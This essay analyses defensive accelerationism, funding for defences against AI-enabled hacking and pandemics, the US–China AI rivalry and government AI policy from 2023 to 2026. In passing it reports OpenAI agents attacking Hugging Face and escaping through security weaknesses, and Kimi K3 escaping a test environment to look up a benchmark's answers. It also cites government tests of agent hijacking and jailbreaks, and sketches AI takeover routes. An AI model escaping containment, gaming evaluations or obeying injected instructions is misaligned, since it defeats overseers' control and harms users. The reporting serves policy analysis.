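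Repairs also have to be nearly complete. If a program has 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 99% of them, ten remain. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each of those ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8^10). If defenders fix 99.9%, one flaw remains and the attacker's chance falls to 20%.

Biology is harder to defend because, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, nobody can rewrite the human body the way a programmer rewrites code. An AI model that designs biological molecules well could help with both vaccines and viruses. But design is a small part of making a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Instant design would have saved only those few days, whereas a virus spreads without trials or factories. Better AI design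 would therefore favour attackers while vaccine testing and manufacturing remain slow, but could favour defenders if those steps became fast.

Defenders can also put some protections in place before a threat appears. An air filter works against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. A disease keeps spreading as long as each infected person infects more than one other on average. Buterin imagined a plague in which that number was 18, and suggested that clean indoor air might cut it to 9 or less. His 2025 essay describes a future pandemic that ends after 60% of people wear masks when an air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they have it. If those people infect nobody and the rest behave as before, the number falls to 40% of its previous level. In an outbreak like early Covid, if clean air halved the number from about 3 to 1.5, these measures would reduce it to 0.6 and the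 outbreak would die out. Buterin's imagined plague would keep spreading, because the number would only fall from 9 to 3.6.

Early warning could help with both. Buterin thinks analysis of public information might have detected Covid a month sooner. If cases double every five days, they double six times in a month, so doctors who started a month sooner would face one sixty-fourth as many.

### A head start for defenders

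In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, the company gave early access to organisations that build or maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using it. The model found flaws including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

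This supports Buterin's hope that AI will find flaws that human defenders missed, but those flaws also have to be fixed. Anthropic said at the time that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model. If attackers get one in six months and defenders fix 10% of the original flaws each month, 40% will remain unpatched.

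Anthropic's decision is also an awkward example for anyone who wants defence instead of delay, because it gave defenders a head start by delaying access for everyone else. It was centralised too, since one company chose who would be protected first, and a small firm running old software had to wait for a supplier to send it a fix. In his 2025 essay, Buterin warned about safety plans that rely on central control, because the people in control can become the source of the risk. Publishing the model would have avoided central control, but it would also have given attackers access on the same day as defenders.

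### What the money has paid for

Some of the first large sums for d/acc came from Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency created as a joke. Its makers gave Buterin a huge number of coins in 2021. He passed many of them to an Indian Covid relief group, expecting it to get at most $25 million for them, but it got about $470 million. According to his 80,000 Hours interview, the group spent more than half on fighting Covid and improving India's medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease, which has supported air filters, vaccines, better masks and research on germ-killing ultraviolet light. Buterin thinks this sped up the field considerably, but without a count of infections prevented, it is hard to say how much protection the money bought.

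The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, looked for projects that America needs before advanced AI arrives and that companies will not build fast enough. Its collection *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began with 16 proposals, seven of them on security. One, the Great Refactor, would use AI to remove a common type of security flaw from important open-source code. Another would look for new pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. In the introductory essay, *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that the order in which new capabilities arrive matters, and that AI will not by default neutralise the risks it creates. IFP complains that AI safety researchers have given too little thought to a world in which dangerous capabilities spread quickly.

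By January 2026 the largest result was in science, where IFP reported that one proposal had inspired a new billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation. The Great Refactor had won its author grants to explore founding a non-profit, and other security authors were continuing their projects at existing institutions. Sixteen proposals are too few to prove much, but the difference is consistent with funders finding discovery easier to support than protection. More money may be coming, since the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, a sum that again combines protection and discovery.

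Britain's main project of this kind is the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, run by the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It relies on formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system has certain properties. The original plan was to build tools for writing such proofs, develop specialised AI systems to use those tools, and run trials in physical systems with numerical guarantees of safety. One team, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

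AI then advanced faster than the agency had projected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In late 2025 the agency dropped the plan for specialised AI systems and put more effort into the tools. It later cancelled a second round of trials in physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, and published a revised plan in May 2026. It now wants large groups of ordinary AI agents to write the proofs, and has sought teams to attack the systems that others verify.

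The change of plan gives some support to both sides. Rapid progress in AI made part of a defensive programme obsolete before it was finished, but it also unexpectedly provided cheap labour for the programme. However, a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down, so software free of every listed error can still give a password to someone who asks convincingly.

Investors have started to fund defences too. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, set up a programme in 2024 that covered founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the incubator Y Combinator, runs a fund that backs only companies working on AI safety and security. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he lists investments including a firm that proves where an AI model is running, another that defends small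 businesses against hackers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents and raised $15 million in 2025.

Insurance can reward safety in a way that an ordinary sale does not. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. Covering that risk costs the insurer an average of $100,000 a year. If an audit and repairs halve the risk, the insurer can lower the annual premium by up to $50,000, and the customer gains if the work costs less than the premium savings.

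But insurers depend on losses being mostly independent. If 1,000 customers use the same model and one flaw hits them all, the claims total $5 billion in a single year. Liability insurance also pays only for harm the customer is legally liable for, so it gives little reason to protect strangers where the law makes no one responsible for them. Ralston himself thinks markets alone are unlikely to deal with misaligned AI, permanent authoritarian rule or the loss of a shared sense of reality.

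### What if there are only five years?

Many safety advocates told Buterin that his plan would be fine if powerful AI were 50 years away, but that it might be only five years away. Cleaning the air in most of the world's buildings would take much longer than five years. In the interview, he replied that he was very unsure about the timing, so it made sense to prepare for several possibilities. He added that people who want to delay AI need to know what they would use the extra time for, and building defences is one answer.

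By January 2025 Buterin considered this the most compelling objection to his original essay, and proposed two further measures in case AI risk is high and superintelligence is close. The first is liability. He would prefer to hold users responsible, because they decide what to do with a model. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding responsible the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. More unusually, he suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster. A power company would then have reason to secure its systems against every AI, including those whose developers no court can reach. The rule could ruin a hospital that had taken sensible care, unless it applied only to owners who had neglected basic precautions.

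If liability proved too weak, he would build a "soft pause" into hardware so that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would keep running only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so no government could exempt its own army. The pause would not affect laptops and phones.

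A chip would need all three signatures, so any one of those bodies could shut down the world's AI data centres by refusing to sign. Buterin distrusts central control, yet this scheme would give three organisations a great deal of power, and hackers would have strong reasons to attack them. He calls both measures stopgaps, since he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what now takes a supercomputer. But he endorses them, so the inventor of d/acc does not believe that building defences will always be enough.

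### Defensive for whom?

Many protective tools can also be used to attack. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) raised this problem in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, two days after Buterin's first essay appeared. He observes that countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and that most technologies can be used for both attack and defence. He thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interests a technology serves, though people can honestly disagree about that too.

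Buterin had already conceded that some technologies are hard to classify. He compared defence to freedom, which people value although they disagree about exactly what it covers. Among his examples, the comparison works better for air filters, which can do little harm, than for models that find flaws in software. Those models are useful to whoever has them, so calling them defensive means predicting who will get them first and how fast they will act.

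The d/acc label is also open to abuse. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something, people in the Ethereum world tend to change their behaviour by about 10% and spend the other 90% of their effort redescribing what they were already doing. AI companies could easily do the same. Funders can guard against this by asking for a measured result, such as how many flaws a tool has fixed or how much filters reduce the spread of a disease in a building.

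### Who pays for protection?

Safety is often a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay. A restaurant that cleans its air also protects everyone its customers meet afterwards, but it can't charge them. Nielsen thinks d/acc leaves this problem open, because it appeals to developers' values without explaining how to make safety more profitable. He points out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and suggests that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

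Buterin has spent years on ways to fund public goods. In one of them, quadratic funding, a project that receives contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets a total of

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²,

with a common pot supplying whatever the contributors did not. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pot. If one person gives $100, it gets $100 and the pot adds nothing. The formula therefore rewards projects that help many people a little, as most defences do.

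Quadratic funding fails if donors collude. Two friends who give a billion dollars each would qualify for another two billion, which would empty any ordinary matching fund, so Buterin designed a version that limits the subsidy for each pair of donors. Quadratic funding can also become a popularity contest that rewards visible apps but not the obscure software they depend on. In his newest method, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors have no time to make.

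These methods improve how money is divided, but someone still has to provide it. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many neglected defences against disease would need perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. CNAS projected that American spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone would be about 140 times that, so the economy plainly has enough money. But taxpayers or donors would have to decide to spend it on defences, as they did with solar power.

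### When a defence has to work the first time

Buterin writes that a hostile AI might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Each of these threats has a matching defence. Fixing cybersecurity would rule out many of the disasters people fear, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did escape through security weaknesses.

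However, defences have usually improved by trial and error, and Buterin accepts that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors to try again. He also doubts that people using ordinary tools could compete with a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI, beginning with devices that connect brains to computers. Wiblin doubted that these would arrive in time, and thought that adding a human to a superintelligent machine would be like building an aeroplane around a bird. Buterin replied that today's AI already learns from what humans have written and filmed, so human minds may have more to contribute to AI than a bird has to an aeroplane. Even so, he has not shown that human minds would still be useful once the machine had finished learning.

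Human attackers might be enough to cause a disaster. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put to Buterin an argument by Wei Dai, a computer scientist and cryptographer. If AI speeds up research in every field, a single technology that greatly favours attack could destroy civilisation, however well defence works elsewhere. Suppose AI opens up 20 new technologies, and each has an independent 5% chance of being impossible to defend against. The chance of getting at least one such technology is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

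Buterin answered that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he is not sure that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. A strong defence in one area helps when an attack has to pass through several stages. Secure computers might stop an AI from taking over a laboratory and making a virus there, but they would not stop a person who already had the virus.

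Nielsen's worst case is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make if anyone knew how. Nobody knows whether any exist. He finds d/acc very sensible if none do, but if some do, he thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to discover them. That would mean holding back some research, however good the defences were.

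## Would safer AI help the United States compete with China?

Anyone in Washington who proposes holding back AI research soon has to explain what China would do in the meantime. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

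The rivalry claim accepts the goal of beating China and presents safety as a way to achieve it. It covers four separate arguments:

- *Trade*: foreign customers will prefer AI they can trust. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, want the United States to offer the safest and most reliable AI as well as the most capable.
- *Theft*: well-guarded models are harder to steal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for government help against Chinese espionage in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025.
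- *Arms*: armed forces can rely only on systems they control. Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio argued in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025 that the country that learns to keep AI aligned will have AI that fights for its interests.
- *Accidents*: a disaster in America would hand China the lead, as CNAS fears in its warning about an AI Chernobyl.

### Do foreign customers choose the safer model?

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task as agents running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords. When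 testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Developers were relying on DeepSeek's models anyway. NIST also reported that downloads of the models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, and the count started in the month DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. Still, the rapid spread of a model this easy to hijack suggests that safety does not decide what people choose.

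CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which complicates the usual explanation that Chinese models are popular because of their low prices. Openness may matter more. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers. A bank in Jakarta that runs the model itself can keep its customers' data away from the American and Chinese governments, and neither can cut off its access, so the Chinese model may be the more trustworthy choice for that bank. Download figures don't show how many users choose a model for these reasons.

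Chinese models have also become harder to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on that model, which Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released in June. Two weeks later, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI. CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April.

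| Chinese model and test date | Compared with American models | Safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | complied with 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak (R1-0528) | NIST |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about eight months behind | – | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | resisted all public hijacking attacks; answered far more sensitive biology questions than US models | CAISI |
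| Kimi K3, July 2026 | reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack; the best US models averaged 28.5 | did not stop it from attempting attacks | UK AISI and CAISI |

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to sell, but its praise for GLM-5.2 suggests that it reports its findings honestly. GLM-5.2 was still breached sooner than closed American models when an automated system repeatedly generated new attacks. But Chinese developers closed much of the gap in resistance to hijacking within a year. If they can copy security as fast as other abilities, security will not be a lasting selling point for American models.

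The remaining weakness mostly endangers people other than the buyer. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but when ten test tasks asked it to build a working attack, it never refused. People who run an open model themselves can also remove its refusals. Foreign customers have as little reason as American ones to pay extra to protect strangers, so the trade argument does not apply to this weakness.

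### Thieves, armies and accidents

The argument about theft is stronger because it does not depend on what customers want. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model at once, however long it took to build. Amodei warned the Council on Foreign Relations that some secrets worth $100 million amount to "a few lines of code", and that thieves may already be taking them. Better security also keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, so people worried mainly about China and those worried mainly about AI can support the same measures.

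Securing model weights may lengthen America's lead, but it can't make that lead permanent, because rivals can also catch up without breaking in. Arbel and Tokson describe several ways to do so. One is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, distilled its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A product can also help competitors by showing that an approach works. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model, but DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own four months later.

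Rosenblatt is right that armies need AI they can control, because an enemy will try to deceive any system it faces. If an army's agent obeys instructions hidden in documents, for example, an enemy could plant a document to misdirect it. Like an agent's faked results, this fault hurts the customer, so a defence ministry should be willing to pay to fix it.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, however, thinks moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He has ordered the military to put AI into a range of systems and to accept that its alignment will be imperfect. Arbel and Tokson cite Ukraine as an example of where this leads, because both sides there use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. Rivalry gives armies a reason to want AI they can control, but it also gives them a reason to deploy AI before they can control it. Even an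 AI that obeyed its generals perfectly would still be unsafe for anyone they did not mean to protect.

CNAS's argument about accidents assumes that a disaster in America would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones. Events in the summer of 2026 were a small test of this. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so customers who lost faith in OpenAI had a new Chinese model to try. Yet by September OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. Kimi K3 also had an incident in August, when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If a Chinese model that Americans can download caused a disaster in the United States, voters might demand rules for every model, including American ones.

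### Does China pay for safety?

China imposes safety requirements on its AI companies. This is evidence against the assumption, held by many people on both sides of the American debate, that Chinese companies spend nothing on safety and that every American precaution therefore sets the United States back. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

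Much of this is censorship. The forbidden questions include many about politics, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. A model can pass a censorship test and still help someone attack a power station. But building, testing and registering a censored model also takes time and money, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones despite that burden, though they might have been closer without it. The rules also exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so their effects don't show how much a strict limit on training would set companies back.

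Chinese officials have also paid attention to other dangers. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke list further steps, including work since 2023 on a general AI law and, in February 2025, a Chinese counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. These plans and organisations are weak evidence of what companies do.

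Moonshot's next model is better evidence. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model solved 81.0% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5%.

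That is a real sacrifice, because the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, and the released one did not. Moonshot appears to have kept most of what its ordinary customers wanted, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot did not publish a coding score for the uncut version, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering also made the model slightly worse at coding.

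The cut did not make the model safe. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on Moonshot's hacking test, so the score more than doubled between the two releases even after the filtering. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the new model matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, which no open-weight model had done before. Moonshot slowed the spread of dangerous skills a little while those skills were improving very fast.

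Moonshot's motives may have been mixed. Washington had accused it in July of using banned American chips, and K3's escape had brought further scrutiny. A week before the launch, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. The proposal came too late to have prompted the filtering, though Moonshot may have known it was coming. Whatever the reason, a leading Chinese company gave up some performance for safety. American opponents of regulation often assume that no Chinese company would do this.

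### How much time does a lead buy?

Opponents of regulation use the same rivalry to argue that the United States can't risk any delay. Vice-President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Donald Trump, who has refused to slow the industry, made the same point in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

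Safety advocates can reply that America is ahead and could use part of its lead for caution. If Chinese companies are eight months behind and continue at full speed while American companies stop for three months, the lead falls to five months. China would overtake only if the halt lasted more than eight months, and by then its companies would have run out of American advances to copy and would have to make their own. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 together lasted less than a month.

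The lead may be shorter than eight months in the most dangerous skills. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the lead is four months, a three-month halt would reduce it to one month.

Export controls on chips are meant to extend the lead. Amodei called them the most important policy for American national security. He reasoned that although the cost of a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year, a company with more chips can always build a better model than one with fewer. Chips are also much harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson note that the leaders in advanced chipmaking machines have kept their advantage for decades because it depends on factories and on skills that can't be downloaded.

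But some chips get past the export controls. Amodei said DeepSeek had used some smuggled chips, and conceded that the controls might encourage China to develop better chips of its own. The controls also keep American chips out of a huge market. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

Even a long lead allows more caution only if the leader chooses to use the extra time that way. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever dominates AI will dominate militarily and economically "everywhere", which also gives the leader a strong reason to use the whole lead to go faster. Any company that waited alone would also lose ground to its American rivals, so a law would have to bind them all without driving researchers or customers abroad.

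### Does talk of a race make one more likely?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric five years before ChatGPT. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, points out that China's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most mental work as well as people. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. He argues that the real race is between American companies, which invoke China to resist rules. For example, a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

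This is persuasive about Beijing's stated plans, but those plans may not matter much, because a company can race to build AGI even if its government has other priorities. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best American models without a national project behind it.

The critics' more important claim is that talking about a race can cause one. When one country speeds up because it fears the other, the other sees the investment as a threat and speeds up too. International relations scholars call this spiral the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, both countries could lose control of the AI they had built, or the race could make war more likely. For instance, a nuclear power might be tempted to strike before a rival's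 AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles. Some analysts doubt that even superintelligence could defeat every countermeasure and disarm a nuclear power, but a government that feared being disarmed might still strike first.

There is little evidence that rhetoric itself has done harm. The best example comes from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the same political problem that American safety advocates face over competition with China.

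People who defend talk of a race with China usually say that officials won't listen without it. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who criticises the habit, told Transformer, calling this an open secret in Washington. CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows that invoking China can help, since competition with China gave an office that used to have "safety" in its name a task that Trump's officials valued. But it is at least as effective for people who want no rules. A senator who believes that coming second means subjugation has a strong reason to fund tests of Chinese models, but a stronger reason to vote against any delay to American models.

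Some ways to get an official's attention are less risky. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes keeping a general technological advantage over China, which most American politicians want, from racing to superintelligence, which it argues is self-defeating. Amodei said in 2025 that the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, was misnamed because it really measured risks to national security. An office that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is useful to Americans whether their country is ahead of China or behind it.

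## Which of these arguments did governments adopt between 2023 and 2026?

Governments repeated these arguments far more often than they imposed requirements on companies because of them. Officials used the adoption claim most often, whether they wanted rules or wanted none.

### Trust as a reason for safety, 2023–24

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, ministers made the adoption claim almost word for word, arguing that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which would reduce demand and hinder innovation. They set out five principles, beginning with safety, and asked existing regulators to apply them, but gave companies no new legal duties.

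Joe Biden's administration also began with voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven American companies promised to ensure that their products were safe before releasing them. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

In October, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) opened with Biden's argument that the country could not enjoy AI's benefits without reducing its risks. However, the order's one strong duty on AI companies rested on national security. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for national defence, to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Donald Trump revoked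 the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

The international meetings produced only promises. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They justified safety mainly by that danger and hardly argued that safety helps progress. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments were describing safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Sixteen companies also made promises there that no government could enforce. They said they would publish safety frameworks, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

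Elizabeth Kelly, director of the new US AI Safety Institute, made the adoption claim in June 2024 slides published by NIST (2024): "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." A month earlier, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had made a shorter version of the claim, "Safety fosters innovation," in a Commerce Department announcement of the institute's strategy.

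Kelly's slide accurately labels the chain "Our belief". Americans have since used AI much more without trusting it more, so trust cannot be as necessary as the chain implies. The institute tested models by agreement with their developers and could not require a company to submit one.

### The word "safety" falls out of favour, 2025

The next summit took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Vice-President JD Vance told the other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He asked for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it. Vance rejected the compatibility argument by treating safety and progress as competing goals and favouring progress.

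The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, but for different reasons. Britain complained partly that the statement did too little about national security, which is not an accelerationist objection.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the same change in other institutions. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote a voluntary code of conduct that covered tests for biological threats and for models that can copy themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety". The G7 leaders still wanted firms to adopt AI and published a plan to help small businesses do so, but they no longer presented safety as the way to achieve that.

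Trump's influence explains much of this, but not all of it, as Kraus shows. France had proposed in 2022 that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, well before Trump's election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and a French company, Mistral, had raised €105 million to compete with it. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company.

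Two of the main government testing centres changed their names in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Its new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

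But both centres kept testing models for dangerous abilities. CAISI published all its reports on Chinese models after the word "safety" was removed from its name. Judging government policy by its vocabulary would have meant overrating the commitment in 2024 and underrating it in 2025.

The Trump White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) keeps the adoption and capability claims and uses them to justify research and standards. It attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It also calls for research into how models work, because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. The plan creates no duty for AI companies to test anything, and the passage that critics and supporters quote most warns that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

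### The laws that bind

Binding rules came from the European Union and from American states.

| Law | Takes effect | What developers of the most powerful models must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
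| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The EU's lawmakers used the argument that safety encourages adoption, but they also imposed legal duties. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among the act's purposes, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The act therefore counts against the idea that politicians talk about adoption only to avoid regulating.

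The EU's experience also shows that the argument that safety serves progress does little to protect a law when economic priorities change. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that simpler rules would help European firms compete. The act's drafters and those who wanted to delay its rules both said they were helping European companies use AI.

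California's history suggests that an AI safety law is easier to describe as good for innovation when it demands less of developers. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, citing the risk to innovation among his reasons. The bill would have made developers take steps to prevent catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they are already doing, and said that California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive. This is the modest sense of "compatible", that safety hinders the industry little, so he did not need to show that SB 53 would bring AI's benefits sooner.

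New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires audits of large frontier developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state. None of the three states requires approval before a company releases a model.

Federal politicians disagreed over whether states should have such laws at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an order against what his officials called a costly patchwork of state rules. In March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

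Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years and writing existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Companies would get a single set of rules in exchange for some federal duties. Having fewer laws to follow would give them a reason to support regulation whether or not safety increases trust, prevents a backlash or improves a product.

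Abroad, governments were saying less about danger. Britain called the first summit the AI Safety Summit, France called its summit the AI Action Summit, and India called the fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. The delegates' declaration in New Delhi linked secure and trustworthy AI with economic and social benefits but imposed no duties on companies. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

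### What Mythos changed in Washington

Two months after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, a model highly skilled at hacking. According to NPR's report *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, carried by Michigan Public, the announcement alarmed officials and led the White House to back some safety measures. On May 6, NIST announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their new models before release. NIST later took the announcement down without explanation, CIO Dive reported.

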